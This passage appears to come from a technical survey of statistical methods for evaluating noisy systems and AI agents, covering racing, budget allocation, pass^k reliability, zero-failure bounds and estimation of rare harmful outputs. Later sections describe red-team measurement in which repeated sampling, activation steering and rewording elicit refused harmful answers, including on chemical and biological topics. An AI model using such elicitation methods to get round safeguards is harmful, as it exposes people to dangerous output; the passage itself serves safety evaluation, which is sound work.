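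*Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, 2009) uses races to choose the survivors in each generation of CMA-ES. Each generation keeps several candidates, so a candidate can leave the race early by securing a place as well as by being eliminated. If the engineer keeps four of the eight gaits, the race can accept A and reject H after 7 timings. Most of the timings then go to D and E, the gaits on either side of the cutoff, and the engineer doesn't need to know whether A is faster than B.

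Their intervals don't assume normally distributed errors, only that every score lies within a known range of width R. The Hoeffding version extends

R√(ln(2b/δ)/(2t))

on either side of the average of t tests, where b is the number of intervals and δ the accepted chance of any error. The Bernstein version also uses the observed standard deviation s:

s√(2 ln(3b/δ)/t) + 3R ln(3b/δ)/t

The Bernstein interval is narrower when scores vary little compared with their possible range and there are enough tests to make the second term small. If a race fills all the places before reaching its limit, all the survivors belong there with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit starts at three tests per candidate, grows by half after an undecided race, up to a cap of 50, and shrinks after a decided one.

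Heidrich-Meisner and Igel tested the method on control problems with random starting positions, including getting a weak car out of a valley and moving a jointed swimmer forward. They found that races made learning faster when each method used its best setting. They also conclude that races are less sensitive to the choice of settings, but the evidence for this is mixed. On the basic car problem, both kinds of race succeeded in over 80% of trials at all nine settings, while ordinary CMA-ES did so at 18 of 32, though eight of those 32 settings used only one test per candidate. On the three-part swimmer, ordinary CMA-ES succeeded in over half the trials at 11 of 12 settings, while the two kinds of race did so at six and five of nine. On the four-part swimmer, the races failed, probably because the cap of 50 let generations use too many tests.

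The formal guarantee seems to have contributed little in the later generations. With five candidates, a limit of 50 tests each and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding interval at the limit still extends 30% of the range of possible scores in each direction, so it can separate only candidates whose averages differ by more than 60% of that range. Late races usually reached the limit, and the candidates with the best averages then survived. On the harder version of the car problem, less strict confidence levels improved performance.

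A race can also save tests by checking less often. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, in *Non-linearly increasing resampling in racing algorithms*, argue that the standard schedule of one new test per round is not the best. If the engineer checks the gaits only after 3, 6, 12, 24 and 50 timings, there are 40 intervals instead of 400. Each interval then has to extend only 3.23 standard errors from the mean instead of 3.84, which cuts the timings needed to separate two gaits by 29%, not counting any extra timings made while waiting for the next check.

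### Halving the field and optimal allocation

Successive halving, which needs no confidence intervals, divides the budget equally among rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each one. With 160 timings, the engineer times all eight gaits 7 times, the best four another 13 times and the best two another 26 times. The budget is fixed in advance, but each round drops candidates even when the evidence against them is weak.

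Optimal computing budget allocation, or OCBA, comes from research on simulation. It divides a fixed budget so as to make the chance of picking the best candidate as high as possible. For normally distributed noise, an approximate solution gives each candidate i other than the leader a number of tests

Nᵢ proportional to (σᵢ/Δᵢ)²

where σᵢ is its noise and Δᵢ its gap to the leader. The leader gets σ_L√(ΣNᵢ²/σᵢ²), where σ_L is the leader's noise and the sum covers the other candidates. In practice the tester runs a few tests of each candidate, estimates the gaps and the noise, distributes the next batch by the formula and then updates the estimates.

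The table shows how each method would divide 160 timings. The race column assumes the averages are close to the true speeds, and the OCBA column assumes the engineer already knows the gaps.

| Gait | True speed | Equal repeats | Race | Halving | OCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 20 | 50 | 46 | 72 |
| B | 14 | 20 | 50 | 46 | 71 |
| C | 12 | 20 | 27 | 20 | 8 |
| D | 11 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 4 |
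| E | 9 | 20 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| F | 8 | 20 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| G | 6 | 20 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| H | 5 | 20 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Chance of not picking A | | 6% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Equal repeats would need 46 timings of every gait, or 368 in total, to match halving. OCBA would do somewhat worse in practice than in the table, because a single timing gives only a rough estimate of a gap.

### Choosing the final candidate

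At the end of a noisy search, someone has to pick one candidate from the last generation, which may contain hundreds. Jaśkowski and Kotłowski (2008), in *On Selecting the Best Individual in Noisy Environments*, compared equal repeats with a tournament that halves the field and with a rule that chooses one test at a time. The rule first tests every candidate once. It then calculates for each candidate

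(gap to the leader)² × number of tests so far

and tests the one with the smallest value. For the leader, the gap is its lead over second place.

Suppose A averages 15.2 after four timings, B averages 14.1 after three, and C scored 12.1 in its only timing. Multiplying each candidate's number of timings by the square of its gap (to B for A, and to A for the others) gives 4.8 for A, 3.6 for B and 9.6 for C. B has the smallest value, so it gets the next timing. Each new timing tends to raise the smallest value, so the values stay roughly level and the number of timings becomes proportional to 1/gap². This is the OCBA allocation for equal noise, but the rule can be used without knowing how large the noise is. A good candidate with one unlucky timing is also tested again eventually, because the values of its rivals keep growing.

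In simulations with 8,192 tests, the rule nearly always matched or beat the tournament. It usually came close to a benchmark procedure that knew the distributions of the noise and of the true scores. The next table shows how many tests equal repeats needed to find an equally good candidate, as a multiple of the number the rule needed. It gives the noise as a multiple of the standard deviation of the true scores.

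| Noise | 32 candidates | 256 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 14 | 99 |
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 51 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 64 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The largest ratios matter least. With noise of 0.5 and 1,024 candidates, equal repeats find a candidate whose lead over the average is about 98% of the largest possible lead, so the extra tests improve the result very little. With noise of 8 and 256 candidates, equal repeats reach only 58% of the largest possible lead, so a better rule makes a significant difference.

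Having too many candidates can also worsen the result. With noise of 8, the rule picked worse winners from 1,024 candidates than from 512, because testing every candidate once or twice left too few tests for the leaders. Jaśkowski and Kotłowski suggest discarding half of the candidates without testing them in such cases, but they have no rule for how many to discard when the noise is unknown.

A search can also keep testing its leading candidate as it runs. In *A steady-state genetic algorithm with resampling for noisy inventory control*, Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2008) evolved plans for when to reorder stock and how much to order. They scored each plan by simulating random demand. Their algorithm gave every new plan 25 simulations. At each step, it also gave 25 more to the plan with the best average, unless that plan already had 1,000. A plan that led through luck therefore got more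 tests until its average fell.

The final plan received 1,000 simulations, while the average plan received only 39. Giving every plan 1,000 simulations, with the same total of one million, produced a worse result. Prestwich and colleagues show detailed results for only one inventory problem, although they report that the genetic algorithms ranked in the same order on others. They had to find the batch size of 25 by trial and error.

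### Retesting when the order is unstable

*A Method for Handling Uncertainty in Evolutionary Optimization* (Hansen, Niederberger and colleagues, 2009) presents UH-CMA-ES, which was designed to tune controllers that damp pressure oscillations in gas turbines. The turbine was running during the search, so the method could use only a few extra tests.

The engineer would time all eight gaits, rank them, and then time two of them again. If a gait that was third now comes sixth, the noise is strong enough to affect selection, and the engineer uses more timings per gait in the next generation. If the ranks hardly change, the engineer can use fewer. The engineer doesn't need to know the range of the scores or the distribution of the noise. But as Heidrich-Meisner and Igel point out, the method adjusts the number of timings for the whole generation, so gait H gets as many as gait A.

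Halim, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation*, adjust both the total number of repeats and how they are divided among candidates. Their method works as follows in each generation.

1. Test every candidate three times.
2. Compare every pair with Welch's t-test, a significance test that allows the two candidates to have different amounts of noise. Record each comparison as a win, a tie or a loss.
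3. Rank the candidates by their number of wins, then by ties.
4. Test the leaders and everyone tied with them again, and return to step 2. Stop when no ties with the leaders are left or when the candidates concerned have reached their limits. The limits average 30 tests at first and are higher for noisier candidates.
5. If too many candidates are still tied with the leaders, raise the limits for the next generation.

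With three timings of each gait, a 95% test needs a difference of about 4.5 centimetres per second to separate two gaits. E, F, G and H therefore lose to A after a total of 12 timings, compared with 18 in the race. The method is quicker partly because its tests don't correct for the number of comparisons. Halim and colleagues accept this because a search needs a good set of survivors, not a perfect ranking.

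They tested the method on 100 problems, which combined ten functions, each with ten settings, with five kinds of noise at two strengths. Each algorithm ran 31 times on every problem, with 100,000 tests per run. The table counts the problems on which the new method was significantly better, no different or significantly worse. The CMA-ES results are for the versions that keep the search within fixed bounds.

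| Compared with | Better | No different | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with adaptive learning rate | 85 | 8 | 7 |
| CMA-ES with adaptive population size | 48 | 15 | 37 |
| CMA-ES with adaptive repeats, equal for all | 45 | 42 | 13 |
| Genetic algorithm, 30 tests each | 42 | 55 | 3 |
| Genetic algorithm, tests in proportion to noise | 71 | 29 | 0 |
| Genetic algorithm, one more test each generation | 68 | 32 | 0 |

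Which method did better depended on the type of noise. When noise was equally strong everywhere, the CMA-ES version with an adaptive population was better on 15 of 20 problems and the new method on four. This agrees with the theory that favours larger populations under constant noise. Of the new method's 42 wins (over 30 tests each), 33 came under noise that was either proportional to the score or repeatedly rose and fell as the score changed. As in the route-finding example, retesting the leaders keeps lucky scores from drawing the search towards noisy candidates.

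Halim and colleagues present the genetic algorithm that allocates tests in proportion to noise as a form of OCBA. But the algorithm ignores the gaps between candidates' scores, so its poor results are not evidence against the full OCBA formula.

### Sharing items while evolving agents

Agent searches usually divide their budget among benchmark items rather than repeats, but they face the same problem. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied searches in which a language model rewrites the scaffold around another model. They used two search programs, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, and four benchmarks that test question answering, fact checking and instruction following. Each search made 80 proposals, and a full evaluation consisted of one trial on each of 300 items.

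A search with no scores made little progress. On the two benchmarks where Luo and colleagues tracked the whole search, scoring on random subsets of the items kept candidates nearly as good as full evaluation did. They then used recorded results from 24 full searches to find out which items are best to score on. They evaluated the first ten candidates on all 300 items and every later one on only 60, then checked how often the scores correctly ordered two candidates that were within 3 points of each other on the full set.

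| The 60 items | Similar pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Informative, shared by all candidates | 73% |
| Informative, different for each candidate | 67% |
| Random, shared by all candidates | 65% |
| Random, different for each candidate | 63% |

An item is informative if some candidates solve it and others fail, because only then can it separate them. Testing candidates on the same items helps for the same reason as a paired comparison, and it helped more when the items were informative. Even the best choice often misorders close candidates, and guessing would be right half the time. The reference is also imperfect because it uses one trial per item.

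Informative items are not typical of the benchmark, so a candidate's average on them is a poor guide to its overall score. A candidate may solve 70% of all items but only half of the informative ones, and would then look worse than an equally good candidate from the first ten. Luo and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the first ten candidates' results and used it to predict each later candidate's results on the other 240 items. This hardly improved the overall ranking, but it helped identify the best candidates. The ten ranked highest scored on average 0.4 points below the true top ten, compared with 1.0 points below without the predictions.

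The full method, EvalAlloc, uses 54 fixed informative items and 6 that vary with the candidate. For 80 proposals, this takes 7,200 trials instead of 24,000. At the end, it runs a form of successive halving over all the candidates, reusing every earlier result. It evaluates them on 30 items and keeps 30 candidates, then on 60 items and keeps 15, then on 120 items and keeps 8. It runs the last 8 on all 300 items and picks the best.

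The whole process used 52% as many trials as full evaluation with ShinkaEvolve and 47% as many with AdaEvolve. It used 65% and 45% as many tokens, respectively. The scaffolds it chose scored 0.1 to 2.8 points higher on new items than those chosen by full evaluation, across all eight combinations of benchmark and search program. The average lead was 1.2 points, but with only three runs per setting, its standard error is also about 1.2. The results are therefore better evidence that halving the evaluations does little harm than that it improves the agents.

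The last stage appears to be worth its cost. Removing it lowered the average score with ShinkaEvolve by 1.7 points and reduced the cost from 44% to 27% of the maximum. The comparison used the same searches in both cases, so luck in the search cannot explain the difference.

### Why repeated checks mislead

Suppose a tester compares two equally good agents using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The tester checks the result after each batch of trials, stopping if it is significant and running another batch if it isn't. The chance of a false alarm is 5% with one check, but it rises to 8% with two equally spaced checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. This happens because the difference between the agents' averages fluctuates around zero as trials accumulate, and each check is another chance to find it beyond the significance threshold. A tester who kept running batches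 indefinitely would eventually get a significant result.

A race controls false alarms from repeated checks by widening its confidence intervals according to the maximum number of checks. An anytime-valid test controls them without a maximum, so the tester can check after every trial and stop at any point.

*PACE* uses such a test to decide whether an agent should accept a change to its own prompt. Like McNemar's test, it uses only the items on which the old and new versions get different results. On each of these it places a bet, starting with an imaginary wealth of 1:

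- it stakes half of its current wealth on the new version;
- if the new version is the one that solved the item, the wealth grows by half, and otherwise it shrinks by half;
- it accepts the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the items run out first.

If the versions are equally good, the wealth is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5. These average 1, so each bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1 however long the betting continues. If the wealth had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a player who stopped there would end up with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of accepting a useless change is therefore at most 5%. For an error rate of at most α, the threshold is 1/α.

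Eight wins in a row raise the wealth to 25.6, which is enough for a change to pass. With one loss, it needs ten wins. The wealth tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63% of the bets. In the earlier example of two agents with scores of 64% and 60%, the better one won 70 of the 120 items on which they differed, or 58%. A stake of one half would therefore usually reject this 4-point gain. A stake of one sixth suits it better, but reaching 20 would typically take about 215 items on which the agents differ, or about 900 items in all.

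### How PACE performed

The experiments in *PACE* used small models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The baseline was the usual rule, which accepts any change that raises the score on 40 items. *PACE* used a separate set of 120 items to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement.

In one experiment, the prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was a large real improvement. On school mathematics problems, the usual rule accepted an average of three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them were false improvements. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules improved accuracy by 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the usual rule gained 54, but the usual rule's results varied so much over five runs that the difference may be due to chance.

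In the other experiment, no large improvement was available and the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. On the same problems, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those acceptances were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy as a result. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run and kept accuracy within about a point of its starting value.

These results show the danger of accepting every higher score more clearly than they show the value of betting. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did about as well as PACE in both experiments. PACE's advantage is that it can stop early, and in the first experiment it used about 18% fewer trials than the usual rule.

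The planted improvement was also very easy to detect. If PACE uses each of the 40 items once, a new version must lead by at least eight items, or 20 points, to pass. When the planted improvement was only 18 points, PACE gained an average of 14 points. Many real changes to an agent are worth only a few points, and with 40 items PACE would reject almost all of them.

The 5% limit also applies to each candidate, not to the whole run. If a search tests 100 useless changes, it may accept up to five on average. If the tests are independent and each has the full 5% chance of accepting a useless change, the chance of accepting at least one is over 99%. To keep that chance below 5%, the tester could raise the threshold from 20 to 2,000, but a change would then need 19 wins in a row instead of eight. The tester would also need to know the number of candidates in advance. A version of the test that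 adjusted its threshold during the search sometimes missed even the large planted improvement.

Reusing the same 40 items weakens the guarantee further. A bet is fair only if a useless change is no more likely to win than to lose on the next item. If earlier results on the same items influenced which changes the search proposes, a change may win only because it suits those items. *PACE* offers no proof for this case and relies on its experiments.

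## How many trials a reliability or safety score needs

An average score does not show whether an agent will handle the same request correctly every time, and it shows little about rare harm. An agent that deletes a customer's data in one session out of 10,000 loses only 0.01 percentage points. Measuring consistency takes several trials of every item, and measuring rare harm can take thousands of trials in total.

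### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose an airline tests two agents on refund requests, and both succeed in 90% of trials. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every request, while agent B always succeeds on nine requests out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Running each request once is not enough to distinguish them. But if customers send each request eight times, agent A gets all eight right for only 43% of the requests (0.9⁸), compared with 90% for agent B.

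The measure pass^k is the probability that k independent attempts at an item all succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does. Both are averaged over the items.

| Attempts (k) | A: pass^k | B: pass^k | A: pass@k | B: pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 90% | 99.99% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% | almost 100% | 90% |

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced pass^k for work where every customer needs the right outcome. pass@k suits tasks like programming, where automated tests can pick out one working attempt from several failures. Agent A would be the better choice for those tasks because a retry nearly always succeeds. Agent B's failures are easier to manage in customer service because the airline can find out which requests the agent gets wrong and send them to staff.

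### Estimating pass^k

Suppose a tester runs m trials of an item and c of them succeed. The standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. For pass@k, it is the share of groups with at least one success:

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

Here C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a, which is zero if k is larger than a. With nine successes in ten trials, pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%. The tester needs at least k trials per item. For example, five trials aren't enough to estimate pass^8, because they contain no group of eight.

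Raising the observed success rate to the power k instead gives an estimate that is too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Here it would give 0.9⁵, or 59%. If an agent solves an item half the time, its pass^2 is 25%, but the estimate after two trials is 0%, 25% or 100%, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which averages 37.5%. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out. Raising the average score of the whole benchmark to the power k is worse still, because it gives 43% for both of the airline's agents.

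Using only the minimum of k trials gives a very rough estimate for a single item. If an agent solves the item 90% of the time, the standard error of pass^8 is 50 percentage points with 8 trials, 31 with 16 and 21 with 32. The first doubling reduces the error more than the square-root law implies. One failure lowers the estimate from 100% to zero with 8 trials, but only to 50% with 16.

Repeating items can therefore be a better use of trials here than adding new ones, but only if the items are about equally hard. The table gives the standard error of pass^8 over a wider population of items, for a budget of 800 trials.

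| Items × trials of each | Every item solved 90% of the time | Success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 8 | 5.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 50 × 16 | 4.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 25 × 32 | 4.2 points | 4.7 points |

Like any average of repeated trials, these estimates require the trials to be independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an attempt must not change the outside world for later ones, so the airline's tester has to restore the database after each refund.

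### Measured gaps between one success and several

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both measures from their ten runs of each agent on SWE-bench Verified. The last column shows what pass^5 would be if every item were equally hard for the agent.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^5 with equal items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

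Both agents fall between the airline's two. Dividing pass^5 by pass@1 gives the chance that a success will be followed by four more on the same item, which is 45% for DeepSWE-preview and 77% for Devstral-2. So after DeepSWE-preview fixes a bug once, it is more likely than not to fail at least one of the next four attempts at that bug.

Stronger models have the same problem. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that take several steps in real software products and gives no partial credit. In three trials per task, Kimi-K3 succeeded every time on 58.8% of the tasks and at least once on 87.6%, so the outcome varied on about 29%. For GPT-5.5, the success figures were 57.6% and 83.0%.

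*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves always, sometimes or never. A task's group can depend on the number of trials. A task that an agent solves 90% of the time will look like an "always" task in 73% of tests with three trials, but in only 35% of tests with ten. For the same reason, pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k trials, can be compared between benchmarks only when k is the same.

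### The Princeton reliability study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked whether newer models are more reliable as well as more accurate. The ICML version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (an earlier version covered 14). Each model attempted GAIA's 165 tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks five times each, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The study excluded 24 other τ-bench tasks in which an earlier audit had found errors.

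For each task, they calculated outcome consistency as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of successful trials. The score is 1 if all five trials agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. Average consistency was low for all the models and did not reliably improve with newer ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability, which also includes robustness to changes in the task and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The agents chose similar kinds of action from one trial to the next, but in a different order.

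Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. A simpler explanation is that the measure also gives high scores to agents that usually fail. An agent with a 5% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the airline's agent A, which succeeds 90% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about GAIA's harder tasks, where some models were more consistent, probably because they usually failed. pass^k avoids this problem because an agent that always fails scores zero.

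Five trials also make agents look more consistent than they are. On a task that an agent solves exactly half the time, the true consistency score is 0, but the average score from five trials is 0.2. This bias affects all the models, so it distorts the absolute scores more than the comparisons between models. An earlier preprint also had a separate error in the consistency calculation, which the ICML version corrects.

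Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections to measuring reliability separately from capability. One is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They agree that this is true at 100% accuracy, but current agents are far from it, and harder benchmarks keep replacing the ones that agents master. The objection is also partly right just below 100%, because the results of an agent that averages 99% can't vary much from one attempt to the next. But an agent with a 99% chance of success on each attempt has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred attempts without a failure.

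The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool shouldn't always offer the same ideas. The researchers reply that users can leave out measures that don't suit their purpose. They add in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to act alone.

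The evidence comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at higher temperatures, which sometimes give the best accuracy.

### After zero failures

Earlier, 100 clean sessions were too few to show that an agent deletes files in no more than one session in 1,000. To find out how many would be enough, suppose the agent fails with probability q in each of n independent trials. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the failure rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

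(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| below 10% | 29 |
| below 1% | 299 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| below 0.01% | 29,956 |
| below one in a million | about 3 million |

The 95% means that a system at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

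The same bound applies to a single item. An agent that solves an item in all eight trials may still fail on it up to 31% of the time.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Allowing one or two failures requires more trials but rejects fewer good systems.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed for "below 1%" | Chance that an agent with a rate of 0.1% passes |
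|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

As with other repeated checks, the tester has to choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before the test begins. If the tester plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Repeats of the same prompts count for less

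The bound assumes independent trials, but repeats of one prompt reveal less about a wider population than new prompts do. Suppose a tester draws 100 prompts and runs each 30 times, for 3,000 trials in all. The earlier formula for problems that share a source provides a rough correction, with each prompt as the source of K trials. The effective number of independent trials is

total trials/(1 + (K − 1) × ICC)

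where ICC is the intraclass correlation. If it is 0.5, the 3,000 trials carry as much information as 3,000/15.5, or about 190. The table shows other ways to divide them.

| Prompts × trials of each | Effective trials | Upper limit after zero failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 × 3 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 300 × 10 | 545 | 0.5% |
| 100 × 30 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 10 × 300 | 20 | 14% |

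Repeating 100 prompts any number of times would give no more precision than 200 independent trials. In a simulated example by Milletarì and Kundu, 20 trials on each of 20 tasks gave a standard error of 7.3 points, compared with 2.5 if all 400 outcomes were treated as independent. The 400 trials therefore gave about as much precision as 47 independent ones.

The correction is approximate because it comes from the variance of an average, while the chance of seeing no failures depends on how failures are spread over the prompts. Suppose 3% of prompts cause a failure half the time and the others never do. The ICC is then about 0.5, and the upper limit for 100 prompts with 30 trials each is 1.5%, as in the table. If the failure rates instead follow a beta distribution with the same ICC, the limit is about 0.75%. A tester who has seen no failures cannot use those results to tell which pattern applies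 or to estimate the ICC. Earlier tests of similar systems may provide a plausible ICC.

This also affects safety results from reliability studies. A model that broke no rules in five trials of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks would have 130 clean trials. If those trials were independent, they would support an upper limit of 2.3% on the violation rate. With an ICC of 0.5, the limit would be nearly 7%.

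### The same request 10,000 times

Repeats are the right method for a question about one particular prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. They compared a single answer at temperature 0 with 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A judge model decided which answers were harmful.

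| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When applied to harm instead of success, pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k answers to a request is harmful. This describes the risk from someone who can keep asking. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 it gave them to more.

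Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, which may account for part of the increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests would have at least one false alarm by the end. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3 suggest that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on those models' answers.

### Weighted sampling of rare failures

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers for every request, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often and then corrected for the alteration. A harmless answer counts as zero, and a harmful one counts as

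(its probability under the original model)/(its probability under the altered model)

The average of these values estimates the original failure rate. Suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered copy gives it once in ten. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000, so the average over all 500 is about 1/10,000. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

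Angell and colleagues altered the model by activation steering, which takes the average difference between the model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. If the multiple is too large, the altered model produces text that the original would almost never write, so a few answers with large weights can dominate the estimate. They therefore mixed the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. They used 10% of the requests to find the settings that should give the least variable estimates.

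The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The agreement is hardest to check for the rarest failures, because if a failure occurs at a rate of one in 10,000, then 10,000 plain samples contain only one on average. The method needs access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

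More efficient estimates also let Angell and colleagues test rewordings. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. Rewording often changed the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be nearly useless for another user's wording.

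Importance sampling can fail without an obvious warning. If a model can go wrong in two ways and the altered copy almost always shows only one of them, the estimate will usually miss the other. When the second does appear, its weight will be enormous. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when the copy fails often.

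Other methods sample only from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) regularly shift the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in failure. In this kind of method, copies of an unfinished answer share its weight, so sampling more continuations of it doesn't inflate the estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of six steps has a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the step before, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance. A few hundred samples per step can estimate each of these chances, while plain sampling would need millions of samples to estimate the whole event.

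### From a test set to deployment

A company that tests 1,000 requests may later serve a billion. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a million requests have a 63% chance of causing it at least once. In practice, some requests are far riskier than others, and a larger group of users will send some that are riskier than any in the test.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this growth from the riskiest requests in a test. They estimate each request's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into the score −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, implies that for many distributions the highest scores grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit this line to the ten highest scores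 and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1 in 100 succeed with probability above 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 with probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 1.78 for the riskiest of 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then succeed about once in 60 attempts, although no request in the test succeeded much more often than once in 10,000.

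They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. When forecasting the chance of at least one harmful output across all requests, the average error was a factor of about 20.

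Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate without sampling. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. The method's predictions there were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases it correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

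The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test. This assumption fails when attackers learn from their failures or users find new applications. The method also needs enough requests for the ten highest scores to show how the extremes behave. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most three orders of magnitude and expect it to work at larger scales. A forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would span six, and no experiment has shown that the line stays straight that far.

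Angell and colleagues used their estimates to make a similar forecast, with good results, but their test was much easier. They split 7,725 rewordings at random into a test set and a "deployment" set only 2.3 times as large, so most of the original requests probably appeared in both.

### Showing a capability and ruling it out

A company may want to know whether a model can break into a protected computer at all. One genuine success shows that it can. If the model succeeds in 5% of attempts, 59 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The tester can stop at the first success, and can give the model better tools or instructions during testing without weakening the conclusion.

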